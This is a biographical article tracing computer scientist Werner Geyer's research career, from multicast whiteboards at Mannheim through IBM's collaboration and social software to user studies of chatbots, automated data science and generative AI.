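# Werner Geyer: from collaboration software to human-centered AI at IBM Research

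## Who is Werner Geyer, and how did he come to IBM?

Werner Geyer is a German-trained computer scientist at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He studies how people work with computers and, through them, with each other. His first systems, in Germany in the 1990s, supported live teaching between universities. At IBM he moved on to software for office teams, including the research behind Activity Explorer, a product that groups files, messages and people around a piece of work. He then studied social networking inside companies and, from the late 2010s, how people work with AI. On his Bluesky profile, he gives his title as chief scientist for human-centered trustworthy AI.

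Most of this work belongs to two overlapping fields. Human-computer interaction (HCI) studies how people use computers and designs ways for them to do so. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) studies how groups use computers to work together. Researchers in both fields publish much of their best work at conferences, three of which recur throughout Geyer's career. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the largest in HCI. The main CSCW conference is also called CSCW. IUI, the conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, covers research that combines HCI and AI. All three belong to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing.

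In the 1990s, Geyer published mostly at multimedia conferences and worked largely on network problems such as delay, lost packets and too much traffic. His first papers at the human-computer interaction conferences CHI, CSCW and IUI date from 2004, 2006 and 2008 respectively, according to dblp's *Werner Geyer*, a publication list in a computer science bibliography.

### Mannheim and Eurecom

Before university, Geyer spent nearly two years as a trainee at BfG Bank in Mannheim and then did a year of civil service. According to the University of Mannheim's alumni page *Werner Geyer*, he studied there from October 1990 to November 1995 for a degree that combined computer science with business administration. He wrote his master's thesis between June and October 1995 at Institut Eurecom in Sophia Antipolis, in southern France. He began a doctorate in computer science at Mannheim in December 1995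 and completed it in March 1999.

Geyer's stay at Eurecom led to his first publications, two conference papers in 1996 with Ernst Biersack and Christoph Bernhardt and a journal article with Biersack in 1999. All three deal with synchronizing stored audio and video. When a server sends a recording over a network, some pieces take longer to arrive than others. A video frame due 40 milliseconds after the previous one may arrive after 15 or 90, which makes the picture stutter. Sound and picture also travel separately, so if the sound takes 50 milliseconds and the picture 200, the speaker's lips trail the voice by 150. The receiving computer usually corrects both problems with a buffer, holding back whatever arrives early and playing each piece when the recording's timing requires it. Buffering delays the start of playback, so the buffer should be no bigger than necessary. The 1999 article deals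 with recordings stored in several places, where the sending machines must also coordinate their start times.

### The digital lecture board

Geyer's doctoral project began from problems with using video conferencing tools for teaching. A joint project of the universities of Mannheim and Heidelberg had been transmitting lectures and seminars with such tools for almost two years when Geyer and Effelsberg (1998) described their shortcomings in *The Digital Lecture Board*. Wolfgang Effelsberg held the Mannheim chair at which Geyer was working. They wrote that the tools did too little to support teamwork, restricted the media a teacher could use, and were hard for non-experts to handle. They proposed a shared whiteboard, a program that shows the same pages of text and drawings on every participant's screen and lets participants add to them. Lecturers could also use it alone to prepare a class.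 Geyer's thesis, which Infix Verlag published in 1999 as the 208-page book *Das digital lecture board*, covers the conception, design and development of this whiteboard for live remote teaching.

The digital lecture board has no central server. Each participant's computer runs its own copy of the program and keeps its own copy of the shared material. When someone draws a line, the program sends that change to the others by multicast, in which the sender addresses a packet to the whole group and the network makes the copies. This design copes well with large groups and with the failure of any single machine, but it is awkward for a student who connects twenty minutes into the lecture. The student's program receives every later change but lacks the pages to which those changes apply. *An Efficient and Flexible Late Join Algorithm for Interactive Shared Whiteboards*, a 2000 conference paper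 by Geyer, Vogel and Mauve, addresses this "late join" problem, which also affects a participant whose computer crashes and restarts.

Suppose the latecomer's program sends a request to the group, and every program that has the pages replies. With *i* latecomers in a group of *n*, there are *i*(*n* − *i*) replies, with a peak of *n*²/4 when half the group is new. In a seminar of 40 where 20 people arrive at about the same time, the participants' machines would send 400 copies of much the same material as class starts.

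Other researchers had found ways to avoid this flood, but Geyer and colleagues objected to all of them. Some multicast protocols could treat a latecomer as someone who had lost every packet and resend them all, but this meant storing the entire session and transmitting pages the lecturer had deleted long ago. A central server could easily supply the current state, but if it failed, nobody could join. The closest predecessor, a Berkeley whiteboard called MediaBoard, needed no server and fetched the visible page first. However, it rebuilt that page by replaying its history, so text reappeared letter by letter, and everyone in the session received the repeated traffic whether they needed it or not.

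The Mannheim design starts by reducing what a latecomer has to receive. A student needs only the list of pages and the contents of the page on screen to follow a lecture. The system can send older pages when somebody turns back to them.

Because there was no server to decide which machine should reply, Geyer and his co-authors used timers, adapting a method from an existing multicast protocol. The latecomer's program sends its request to the whole group, and each receiving machine waits for a period that depends partly on chance and partly on its network distance from the latecomer. The whiteboard program on the first machine to finish waiting checks whether it has the data and is free to send it. If so, it announces itself to the group, which cancels the timers still running on other machines. Usually only one machine replies, and it is fairly close to the latecomer. If no reply comes, for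 instance because a packet went missing, the latecomer's program repeats the request.

In the first version, the two machines then opened a direct connection for the transfer. Experiments showed that this was fragile. A machine could serve only one latecomer at a time, so others had to queue. Occasionally two machines replied, and the unwanted one stayed blocked until its connection timed out. Two students who needed the same page also could not share one transmission.

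For the second version, the group dropped the direct connections and set up a separate multicast group for latecomers. Requests still go to the main session, but the data goes to the latecomers' group, where everyone who is catching up can use it. The latecomer's program first requests start-up information, such as the identifiers already in use, so that it can choose a different one. It then requests the list of pages, followed by the contents of the current page. It requests other pages as people open them, and leaves the group once it has the whole document. The replying machine doesn't have to keep track of which latecomers it is serving, which removes the blocking. A latecomer who has already received a page can supply it to the next latecomer.

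Because the lecturer keeps drawing during the transfer, the latecomer's program stores any changes that arrive and applies them afterwards. The replying machine may itself have missed a packet and pass on a faulty page, so it attaches the highest sequence number it has from each active sender. The latecomer's program can then detect a gap and run the procedure again.

The scheme's drawbacks are that latecomers receive some data they already have and that, under on-demand fetching, a page can be lost if the last participant who holds it leaves. Geyer and colleagues judged from experiments that the extra load was insignificant for a whiteboard and that the saving in network traffic could be rather high. But they printed no measurements and left a quantitative analysis to future work, so the case for the algorithm rests on its design and its use in practice. Several German universities were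 using the whiteboard for live remote teaching at the time.

The Mannheim researchers then turned the whiteboard's method into a general service for programs with shared, changing content, such as networked games. dblp lists the resulting paper under the ACM Multimedia conference of 2000, with Jürgen Vogel as first author and Geyer as third of five. The service also dealt with a weakness in the original method, which was that many latecomers could request the same page at once. Adding the service to an existing shared 3D workspace took less than five hours.

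Multicast also raises a security problem, since anyone who can join the group address can receive what participants send. Geyer and Rüdiger Weis worked on this problem and in 1998 presented a design for a "secure, accountable" whiteboard. In 2000 a larger team with Weis as first author turned to Java Cards, smart cards that run small programs and can keep a user's secret key off the computer.

### TeamSpace and the first years at IBM

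Geyer came to IBM as a postdoctoral researcher in New York State, probably in 1999 or early 2000. He finished at Mannheim in March 1999, and the late-join paper of 2000 still lists his Mannheim address. But he was already working with IBM people by 5 April 2000, the date of an internal IBM and Boeing document on virtual meetings that he wrote with five others. His first known IBM site is Hawthorne, New York, part of the Thomas J. Watson Research Center, which he gives as his address in the February research report *TeamSpace* (Geyer, Richter and colleagues, 2001).

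TeamSpace was a web-based workspace for teams spread over several places and companies. IBM and the aircraft maker Boeing developed it jointly, working with Heather Richter of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Over several years of interviewing and observing engineering teams, Boeing's researchers had found that team members spent most of their working time coordinating their own work with everyone else's, which CSCW researchers call articulation work. The engineers rarely regarded this as their real job. They also moved constantly between working alone, talking informally and sitting in meetings. Most software supported either live conferencing or work at different times, but TeamSpace was meant to support both.

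The prototype concentrated on meetings. Participants used shared tools for slides, agendas and action items, and a program on the server recorded and timestamped every event in those tools. The audio came from an ordinary telephone conference, because sound sent over the network was too poor for automatic transcription. Afterwards, anyone on the team could open the meeting in a viewer and play the recording from points marked on a timeline, such as a change of slide, a new agenda item or a particular person speaking. In one of the report's scenarios, two engineers half remember that a colleague, Sally, mentioned a useful contact. They use the timeline to find where Sally was talking, replay the right part and get the name.

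Geyer's late-join work and TeamSpace both aimed to help people who had missed something. The whiteboard algorithm saved time by discarding the history and sending only the current page, but TeamSpace kept the history because a team member who missed a meeting may need to know why the others reached a decision as well as what they decided.

In 2001, it was unclear how much people would use such recordings. Geyer and colleagues distinguished five kinds of user, from someone who had attended the meeting to someone examining the project's history long afterwards, and built the first viewer mainly for recent meetings. They described the scenarios for these users as goals that the prototype only partly met. Studies with project teams were just beginning, and the prototype stored its data in plain files that could not have supported many users. Richter later extended the evaluation in her doctoral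 research with a long-term trial in a university research group. The trial showed in detail how people review meetings and revealed several barriers to getting much benefit from the recordings.

*A Team Collaboration Space Supporting Capture and Access of Virtual Meetings* (Geyer, Richter and colleagues, 2001) described the system and appeared at GROUP, an ACM conference on supporting group work. Gregory Abowd of Georgia Tech joined the team for a companion paper, with Richter as first author, which appeared the same autumn at UbiComp, the conference on ubiquitous computing. With the GROUP paper, Geyer moved from writing for multimedia engineers to writing for people who study collaboration.

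By August 2003 he had moved to Cambridge. *Supporting Activity-centric Collaboration Through Peer-to-Peer Shared Objects* (Geyer, Vogel and colleagues, 2003) gives his address as IBM's site at One Rogers Street. Vogel was still at Mannheim, so the two had kept working together after Geyer's move. Geyer's new group was Collaborative User Experience, which Irene Greif directed. It had been Lotus Research, the research arm of the office software maker Lotus, by then part of IBM. The group did CSCW research and, according to IBM's description, reproduced in *IBM Research* (2003), worked closely with the designers of Lotus products. Ideas that succeeded there therefore had a fairly short path into software that IBM sold.

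## What did he build and learn about collaboration and social software at work?

Geyer's main project in Greif's group grew out of the trouble people have running work through e-mail. E-mail suits short exchanges but becomes unmanageable when a job lasts for weeks or involves many people. A shared workspace, which keeps a team's documents and discussions in one structured place, handles large jobs better, but few people will set one up to get comments on a single file. Workers therefore had to guess at the start how large a job would become, and a wrong guess was awkward to correct. *Explorations in an Activity-Centric Collaboration Environment* (Brownholtz, Geyer and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a chat that has to continue by e-mail, where someone typically pastes the whole conversation into one message as a single block of text. It is also hard to bring a new colleague into an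 e-mail discussion already under way, a difficulty much like the late-join problem Geyer had worked on in Mannheim.

The group responded by organizing collaboration around the work instead of the tools, an approach it called activity-centric collaboration. Geyer developed the prototype, Activity Explorer, with Michael Muller, David Millen, Beth Brownholtz, Eric Wilcox and others. Several of these partnerships lasted. dblp lists papers he wrote with Muller from 2003 to 2024 and with Casey Dugan, another close collaborator, from 2007 to 2025.

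### How Activity Explorer worked

Activity Explorer is built from shared objects, which can be messages, chats, files, folders, to-do items or screenshots that people can draw on. Each object has its own list of people who may open it. A user can attach a new object to any existing one, like replying to an e-mail, and the resulting tree of objects is called an activity thread. Any object can start a thread, so users don't have to create a project folder first. When someone opens an object, its icon turns green on the other members' screens. The 2003 design was peer-to-peer, like the whiteboard, but by 2004 the team had moved the system to a central server.

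In *One Hundred Days in an Activity-Centric Collaboration Environment Based on Shared Objects*, Muller, Geyer and colleagues (2004) explain the idea through three imaginary coworkers. Bob has written a project description for the company website and wants Dan's opinion. Dan is out, so Bob drags the file onto Dan's name in a contact list, which shares the file and starts a thread. Bob then attaches a message asking for comments.

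A few hours later Dan opens the message. Bob sees the icon turn green, realizes that Dan is reading, and adds a chat to the thread. He also shares a picture of part of his screen to show what he wants changed, and they both mark it up. Dan then leaves for a meeting. The chat stays in the thread, so the next day he reopens it to report that he has finished. Bob invites Jane, the web designer, into the chat. She can read the conversation but can't open the other objects, because each has its own access list. Dan shares the final versions, and Jane starts publishing the page.

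The work in this story grows from one file to a small project without anyone having to move it to another tool. Separate access lists let Bob include Jane without showing her everything, but two people in the same thread may then see different parts of it.

### The first hundred days

From 1 April to 9 July 2003, 20 researchers and 13 summer interns used the prototype. The team encouraged interns and their mentors to prepare project proposals in it and otherwise let them use it as they liked. Muller and colleagues analyzed the server logs for all 33 people and interviewed seven of the interns.

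The users created 1,487 objects in 203 threads. The reported mean thread length was 7.02 objects (dividing the two totals gives 7.3, an unexplained difference), and the median was 1. Most threads (113) consisted of a single object, usually a chat, while the longest had 170. If every line in a chat counts as a separate contribution, the mean rises to 26.13 and the median to 5.

Muller and colleagues had expected Activity Explorer to fall between informal and formal tools. Other researchers had found that e-mail threads averaged 2.8 messages over about three days, and that threads in discussion databases averaged between 4 and 5 entries over 33 days. Activity Explorer's threads lasted about seven days on average, which is between the two. But these figures came from different groups of people doing different work, and the Activity Explorer average combined many tiny threads with a few very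 large ones. Muller and colleagues acknowledged this spread and concluded that people were using the system both formally and informally.

The logs give stronger support to the decision to let people mix types of object. Of the 90 threads with more than one object, 73 contained more than one type. The team also examined 737 pairs in which one object was attached directly to another. In 400 of them, one person was adding to their own material. In the other 337, different people had created the two objects, as when a mentor answers an intern's slides with a message. Just under half of those 337 pairs combined different types, so about a fifth of all the pairs were the kind of conversation the designers had in mind, between people and across types of object.

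The interns used Activity Explorer to organize their social life, though the researchers had expected them to set up e-mail lists, as in earlier summers. They made a directory with photographs and biographies, and a thread of tips that reached 74 objects during the study. "I never have used less email," one told the interviewer. Several never installed IBM's standard instant messaging program.

Their large threads also exposed a design mistake. The system sent an alert whenever someone opened an object, which was useful when two people were working on a document but annoying when dozens were reading the same thread. Some interns turned alerts off, and the team later added controls over which alerts people received.

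The study was a weak test of whether office workers in general would take to the system. The users came from the developers' own research group, there was no comparison group, and the interviews covered only interns, who had few established habits at IBM to give up. The logs were also not detailed enough to test one of the main design ideas, that membership would change from object to object, as in the example of Jane. Some researchers said they had used the feature that way, but the interns did not report doing so.

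### Into IBM Workplace

IBM quickly began turning the prototype into a product. In August 2004, company officials showed Activity Explorer as an upcoming part of Lotus Workplace, a new family of office software. Callaghan (2004), in *IBM Sets Sights on Collaboration*, reported praise for the company's vision but also noted that customers had invested heavily in the older Lotus products, Notes and Domino. A vice president at Prudential Financial liked what he saw but had 4,000 applications running on Domino and did not intend to rewrite them.

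Geyer presented Activity Explorer in January 2005 at Lotusphere, the annual conference for Lotus customers and partners. According to CRN's *Random Thoughts From The 'Phere (Lotusphere That Is)*, he explained that closing a single sale could involve instant messages, e-mail, shared workspaces and document stores, leaving related material scattered among them. "We are trying to integrate the tools horizontally," he said. IBM planned to include Activity Explorer in Workplace Collaboration Services 2.5 by the end of that quarter, followed by a version for smaller businesses.

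The first release, however, gave users an activity inbox in addition to their e-mail inbox. Geyer said IBM planned to merge the two over time. Until then, the program would add to the number of places people had to check, which it was meant to reduce. IBM's business partners liked how it connected people with tasks but thought customers would have to rethink how they worked. David Via of the Wolcott Group, an Ohio firm that worked with Notes, called it "role-based not ad-hoc", although the researchers had designed it to let people start work without planning. The interns had needed little persuasion to use the prototype, but they didn't have years of work stored in Notes.

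IBM released Activity Explorer, its first product built around activities, as part of Workplace. Geyer was the first author of the 2006 *IBM Systems Journal* article about the product's development.

Well before Geyer made people's work with AI a research subject in itself, the team used machine learning to deal with too many alerts and overlong lists of activities. FeedMe, which Shilad Sen, Geyer and others presented at CSCW in 2006, used each person's ratings, along with other people's, to learn which alerts that person wanted. A 2007 paper with Lida Li as first author tried to predict how important a shared activity was to each person in it, since the same activity may be urgent for someone writing a report and of little interest to someone who only has to read it. The researchers used support vector machines, which learn from labeled examples how to separate one category from another.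 A 2008 paper at IUI described software that found and recommended material for the activity someone was working on.

### Beehive and the reasons people used it

By 2007 the group was also studying how IBM's more than 386,000 employees, most of whom would never meet, got to know one another. IBM researchers built Beehive, an internal social networking site where people could post profiles, photographs and lists, and connect with colleagues. When IBM showed it at Lotusphere in January 2008, Boulton (2008), in *IBM's Social Beehive and Discovery Search*, described it as an opt-in network. Beehive grew from nearly 300 users in its first three months to the more than 52,000 registered employees reported in Ragan's *How IBM took a page from Facebook*. That was about 13% of the workforce, though some may not have kept using the site.

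In 2008 IBM gave this kind of research a more permanent base by opening the Center for Social Software in Cambridge, with Greif as director. Her group had already been releasing experimental software to employees and observing how they used it, but it had to find help for each project separately. According to Xconomy's *IBM Opens Social Software Research Center in Cambridge*, Greif wanted formal partnerships with IBM's software and consulting businesses and with the office that ran its internal computer systems. The center could also pay student interns year-round. Previously, the group had taken them only in summer.

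Joan Morris DiMicco was the first author of the main studies of why people used Beehive, and Geyer was a co-author. In *Motivations for social networking at work* (2008), DiMicco, Millen, Geyer and colleagues combined an analysis of behavior on the site with interviews. They found that people used Beehive to strengthen weak ties (relationships with colleagues they knew only slightly) and to reach employees they didn't know. Users said they enjoyed connecting with coworkers personally, hoped to advance their careers, and wanted to win support for their projects. A future manager might also see the personal things they shared, such as holiday photographs.

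In *People Sensemaking and Relationship Building on an Enterprise Social Network Site*, DiMicco, Geyer and colleagues (2009) covered Beehive's first three months. Early users found the site particularly helpful for working out what sort of person a colleague was, which the researchers called "people sensemaking". A staff directory lists a job title and a telephone number, but it gives little idea of whether someone is approachable or what they might have in common with the reader.

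Both studies were about people who had chosen to join, so they are better evidence of the site's appeal to its users than of its value to IBM as a whole. DiMicco also worked with three researchers at Michigan State University on a survey of the site's effects. *Bowling Online* (Steinfield, DiMicco and colleagues) found that heavier users reported closer relationships at work and better access to new people and expertise. But well-connected employees may have been more likely to use a networking site, and this kind of survey can't distinguish that from an effect of the site.

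Geyer led work on some of the site's features, including a 2008 study of shared lists, which users could copy from one another and adapt. He also helped study a system of incentives for contributing.

### Recommending colleagues

A networking site is of little use to someone with no connections on it. In 2009 Jilin Chen, Geyer, Dugan, Muller and Ido Guy compared four ways for Beehive to suggest people, in *Make new friends, but keep the old*. The methods drew on different evidence:

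- **Content matching** compared the words in people's profiles and posts and suggested those who wrote about similar things.
- **Content plus link** also compared words, but gave preference to people with some social connection to the user.
- **Friend of friend** suggested people with whom the user shared connections on the site.
- **SONAR**, an IBM system, looked for relationships in records from elsewhere in the company, such as the organization chart and jointly written papers and patents.

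The researchers surveyed 500 users about their personalized recommendations, then ran a field study with 3,000. All four methods helped people add connections. Users responded better to recommendations based on social relationships, which also included more people they already knew. Matching content was better for finding strangers who might interest them.

Acceptance rate alone is a poor basis for choosing how to recommend people. If Beehive suggests a woman's office neighbor, she will probably accept, but she hardly needed software to find him. A stranger in another country who works on the same problem is a riskier suggestion but may be more useful. The results favor first showing newcomers people they already know, so that they have some connections, and suggesting strangers later.

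Recommendations can also change the network they draw on. If a program keeps suggesting people who already have many shared connections, it may make popular employees more popular still. Geyer studied how recommendations affect networks in a 2010 paper with Elizabeth Daly and Millen. Other projects suggested topics for people's profiles, and the Blog Muse system suggested subjects that readers wanted bloggers to write about.

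Through this research, Geyer became involved in RecSys, the ACM conference on recommender systems. dblp lists him among the organizers of its workshop on recommender systems and the social web in 2009, 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2014. He also gave a tutorial on social recommenders with Guy in 2014. He edited the proceedings of the September 2016 conference in Boston with Jill Freyne, Pablo Castells and Sen, his co-author on FeedMe.

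### Letting employees fund projects

Some people had used Beehive to campaign for their projects. IBM's crowdfunding experiments gave colleagues money to support such projects. David Drake of the investment firm LDJ Capital, who interviewed Muller, wrote that Geyer, Muller, Steven Daniels, Todd Soule and John Wafer started the work and that the first trial was in spring 2012. Muller was the first author of the resulting CHI paper, *Crowdfunding inside the enterprise* (2013), and Geyer was the second.

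The trial worked much like Kickstarter, except that the money came from the company. IBM gave each of 511 employees at its Watson research center $100 to spend on colleagues' proposals. Muller described the rules in a *Harvard Business Review* interview that the UK Crowdfunding Association reposted. The trial lasted about a month, and employees lost any money they hadn't committed by the end. Muller, Geyer and colleagues reported in a companion paper from the same year, *Grassroots Innovation and Collaboration through Enterprise Crowdfunding*, that the proposals met a wide range of needs, participation was high and departments had extensive contact with one another.

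About 46% of the employees took part, according to a *Network World* report reposted by UKCFA. It is hard to say whether that is high, because the money cost employees nothing and would otherwise expire, but they had to find time to read proposals that were not part of their jobs. Drake reported that 42% of the funding came from people the project's leader hadn't known, so proposers were evidently not just collecting money from friends.

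IBM ran further trials, including one in 2013 at its Almaden research center in California, where 422 employees could spend $500 each. A project needed enough volunteers as well as enough money to go ahead. *Crowdfunding in the Enterprise and on the Internet* (Vaish, Muller and colleagues, 2015), which Geyer co-wrote, reports that 320 people invested, about three-quarters of those eligible, and that 37 of them also proposed projects. The larger budget may have increased participation, but so may other differences between the laboratories. Geyer also co-wrote a study with Feldmann, Gimpel and colleagues of how employees chose among dozens of ideas in a trial that funded ten.

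For the Almaden report, the researchers interviewed 35 participants and compared their experiences at IBM with crowdfunding on the public internet. People who had backed projects online often wanted a gadget for themselves. At IBM they funded things for the laboratory to share, such as first-aid training, a digital whiteboard and a telepresence robot, which lets a remote worker move around an office and talk to people. One investor worked from Maui and expected the robot to help him directly, but most of its other backers worked at the laboratory and would benefit only from having him more present.

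Vaish and colleagues concluded that crowdfunding at work may be more collaborative and less concerned with personal gain. The rules probably contributed to this, because employees were spending the company's money, couldn't invest in their own projects, and used their real names in front of colleagues. They might have been less generous with their own savings. But the rules may be an advantage for a company that wants employees to pay attention to one another's ideas.

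By December 2013 crowdfunding had spread beyond the research laboratories. Fortune's *How IBM bypasses bureaucratic purgatory* (2013) described an internal platform called iFundIT. A project manager named Hutton had used it to propose Tap-O-Meter, an application that would show employees how much their colleagues were using the apps those employees had built. iFundIT let him take the idea straight to the people who might use it, instead of waiting months for a review board's decision and, if it approved, months more for money and staff.

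## How did his research turn to people working with AI?

Geyer moved to AI gradually. In 2016 and 2017 he published on crowdfunding, employee engagement and an e-mail reminder tool while also working on chatbots for employees. His last crowdfunding paper on dblp dates from 2018. All his papers listed there from 2019 onward are about AI, starting with an interview study of software that automates data science.

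When Geyer turned to AI, he continued to write papers with Muller, Dugan and Millen, who had worked with him on Activity Explorer or Beehive. The group also kept testing prototypes on IBM staff. Its earlier machine learning, as in FeedMe, had run in the background, but with a chatbot, employees interacted with the AI directly.

### Chip, a chatbot for new employees

The first of these studies, *What Can You Do?* (Liao, Davis and colleagues, 2016), was a 17-day test of a prototype agent that helped employees find work-related information. Geyer was the third of five authors. The paper questioned the common advice to make such agents sociable, since people at work may just want an answer. Logs, surveys and interviews showed that employees differed in how much small talk and human-like behavior they wanted. The agent's unprompted messages also risked interrupting people, especially those who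 disliked interruptions at work. Activity Explorer's alerts had caused similar trouble.

The next agent, Chip, answered new employees' questions about matters such as health insurance and IT help. To build it, Chandar, Khazaeni and colleagues used software to find the main topics in e-mails between employees and the company's service center, drew up a list of questions, and had an expert write a short answer to each (*Leveraging Conversational Systems to assists New Hires during Onboarding*, 2017).

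When someone typed a question into the company's instant messenger, one classifier assigned it to a broad topic and another picked the most likely prepared answer. If both results had high enough confidence scores, Chip sent the answer. If only the topic was clear, it searched the company's internal web pages and returned the three best matches. Otherwise it sent an apology. Chip could also look up colleagues and experts but, unlike later generative chatbots, could not compose its own answers.

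The researchers gave Chip to about 340 new hires in the United States, mostly recent graduates, for roughly five weeks. Of 149 exchanges they checked, Chip answered 58% correctly and another 11% usefully but imperfectly. It got 13% wrong, and the remaining 18% were outside its scope. Users estimated its accuracy at 62%. They agreed more strongly that they thought of asking Chip before e-mailing their onboarding specialist (5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7) than before asking a coworker (4.59).

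Chandar and colleagues concluded that Chip could compete with the help new employees already had. The evidence is fairly weak, because only 37% of participants completed the survey, the study had no comparison group without Chip, and respondents still ranked coworkers as the best source of answers.

*All Work and No Play?* (Liao, Hussain and colleagues, 2018), a second paper on the same trial, looked at what people typed when they weren't asking about work. It classified 36.4% of 6,004 messages as conversational and found that 84.9% of users had sent at least one. The proportion stayed fairly steady throughout the trial, so novelty alone does not explain why people chatted. Geyer was the last of the ten authors.

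Users chatted less than the 36.4% suggests, because more than half of those messages were greetings, acknowledgments such as "ok," or the tag "#fail," which the researchers had asked people to send after a bad answer. About 8% of all messages were questions about Chip's life and tastes or about the user, or off-topic requests such as "tell me a joke."

The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could use such remarks to judge how satisfied someone was, and adapt accordingly. They compared the logs with survey answers from 115 users, allowing for how often Chip had apparently understood each person. People who often asked "what can you do?" tended to be less satisfied with Chip's answers, and some users asked it after Chip had made a mistake. Compliments such as "you are smart" were associated with enjoying casual chat, but did not indicate what users thought of the answers. "#fail" was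 a more reliable sign of dissatisfaction.

These associations were modest. The types of conversation and the control measures together accounted for 23% of the variation in satisfaction with Chip's answers and 12% of the variation in enjoyment of playful chat. Liao and colleagues warned that young professionals may be more playful than other employees.

### Data scientists and automated AI

Chip helped people with the paperwork around their jobs, but Geyer's next study was about software that might do a large part of the job itself. AutoAI, also called AutoML, cleans a set of data, tries many predictive models on it and ranks the results. Wang, Weisz and colleagues interviewed 20 IBM data scientists about it for *Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019). More than half of the interviewees worked in healthcare. Geyer was the fifth of nine authors. For their interview method, the researchers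 cited the 2008 study of why employees used Beehive.

Eleven of the 20 interviewees had heard of such systems and five had tried one, so the interviewers showed everyone a demonstration. Reactions were mixed. "AutoAI is the future. I hate it, but it is the future," one said. Many liked the prospect of getting a quick first model to improve on, and some hoped to learn from the code AutoAI produced. One man had given it a problem he had already solved. Its model performed better than his, and he revised his work to match, but he hadn't used AutoAI since. He wondered whether it felt like cheating, or whether he was afraid of putting himself out of a job.

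Others worried about the profession's skills. Data scientists learn a lot about their data by struggling with it, and newcomers who skipped that stage might never understand their data as well. A business analyst with little training might produce a poor model and not realize it.

They also doubted that software could supply knowledge missing from the data. In insurance claims, for example, an emergency room visit may appear only as a set of procedure codes, and somebody has to know which codes belong together. Hospitals may also prefer a published model that other experts have checked, even if a new one predicts better, so a program that searches for the highest accuracy can choose a model the hospital doesn't want.

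Most of the data scientists expected to keep their jobs but to spend less time building models and more time working out what a client or doctor needed. Wang and colleagues concluded that designers should use AutoAI to augment people's work instead of automating it, and wanted it to explain its choices and let people change them.

The researchers also considered how AutoAI might fit into a team, a typical CSCW question. The data scientists usually met to agree on an approach, worked separately, and then met again to compare results. AutoAI could speed up the separate work, and the researchers suggested it could also contribute to the meetings, for instance by pointing out an analysis nobody had tried.

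The interviews record what these data scientists hoped and feared in 2019, but they are weak evidence of what automation would do to their work. Three-quarters had never used such a system, and all the interviewees had reason to hope that human expertise would remain necessary. But one, a manager, asked who would keep paying data scientists $200,000 a year to repeat the same steps, and expected companies to need fewer of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that executives and clients might have different views, and that researchers would need to revisit the question once people were using the tools regularly.

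### What players believed about an AI partner

To collaborate with AI, people need a reasonable idea of what it can do. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) used a word game called Passcode to study how people form such ideas, known as mental models. One player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. Geyer was the sixth of 12 authors.

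The researchers' AI player, WordBot, was a neural network trained on word associations and on the game. They first had to find out how it behaved, because its design didn't predict this well. WordBot could draw on a database with plenty of information about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "paris" were "city," "usa" and "plant."

Eleven people recruited from IBM then played while thinking aloud. Their most common remarks, 18 out of 100, were about moves that surprised or confused them. Some players immediately blamed WordBot, while others thought they were being stupid and justified useless hints.

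For the larger study, 89 people played online as guessers, for either five or ten rounds, and then answered questions about WordBot. Those who had played ten rounds gave no significantly different answers from those who had played five. Winning did make a difference. The researchers divided the players into a more successful half and a less successful half, and found significant differences on three of seven questions. Higher scores mean stronger belief:

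| Belief about WordBot | More successful players | Less successful players | p-value | WordBot's actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts hints to wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | .02 | Rarely did so |
| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | .01 | Never did so |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | .01 | 11% of the time |

The less successful players believed WordBot had more memory and responsiveness than it did. This may be why they lost, since someone who thinks each hint corrects the last guess will read too much into it. But losing may also have encouraged the false beliefs, or some players may have been better at both the game and the survey. The researchers could set the number of rounds but not who won, so they couldn't separate these explanations. The differences are also small enough that, with seven questions compared, they could plausibly be due to chance.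 Still, the result for the number of rounds gives some reason to doubt that a little more practice will correct people's mistakes about an AI system.

A related danger is that people accept an AI system's suggestions without checking them. Geyer co-authored a 2021 CSCW study, with Zahra Ashktorab as first author, on using AI to help people label data without making them rely on it too much. He and his colleagues later returned to both subjects with newer systems. dblp lists a 2025 study of what users know and want to know about a chatbot that can act as an agent, and another of how people rely on AI-generated text that may contain false statements.

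### Automation or collaboration?

By 2020 Geyer was presenting these projects as a single research program. In *Human-Centered AI @ IBM Research*, he and Dugan spoke about automation and collaboration at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They said AI was creating ways to automate work such as driving, writing and drug design, which would affect the people who did it. IBM's human-centered AI research had instead studied how people and AI systems could work "hand-in-hand" towards a result. Their examples included data labeling, tools for data scientists, explanations of AI decisions, and generative models for creative work.

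This is partly a view about what companies should build and partly a prediction about what will work. The interviews with data scientists support the first part because they show that at least some workers prefer collaboration. They don't show that a person and an AI system together will do better than the system alone, which depends on the task and on how good the system is.

IBM Research's *Human-Centered AI* similarly describes the team's purpose as designing and studying forms of interaction that "enhance and extend human capabilities." The team also wants AI systems to be transparent, treat people fairly, respect privacy and meet people's needs. Geyer wrote IBM's explainer *What is human-centered AI?* with Justin Weisz, Claudio Pinhanez and Elizabeth Daly.

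The 2020 talk shows that Geyer was publicly representing this research at IBM by then, but it is unclear when he formally began to lead it. In the following years, he applied the same approach to more kinds of users. In 2023, for example, he co-wrote a study of how machine learning practitioners judge the fairness of text classifiers, and another on automating decision optimization, in which software searches for the best course of action under given constraints.

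### HAI-GEN and the IUI conference

Geyer also founded HAI-GEN, a workshop on human-AI co-creation with generative models, with Lydia Chilton, Ranjitha Kumar and Adam Tauman Kalai at IUI 2020. This was before ChatGPT, when generative AI was still a fairly specialized subject in HCI. Geyer and Chilton helped organize all six editions from 2020 to 2025. Weisz, later first author on IBM's design principles for generative AI, joined them in 2021, as did Mary Lou Maher. Hendrik Strobelt, David Bau, Daniel Buschek, Osnat Mokryn and Orit Shaer each helped with one or more later editions.

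The early workshops were about people with creative skills. *HAI-GEN 2021 2nd Workshop on Human-AI Co-Creation with Generative Models* describes how such people might use a generative model as a source of inspiration, a tool or a creative partner. Its examples range from realistic faces to new antimicrobial molecules.

By the fifth edition of HAI-GEN, in 2024, generative AI had reached the general public, and the organizers were more concerned with control. Users could now describe the result they wanted instead of telling a computer how to produce it. This makes it easier to start but harder to know how to ask for the right thing or correct a result that is nearly right.

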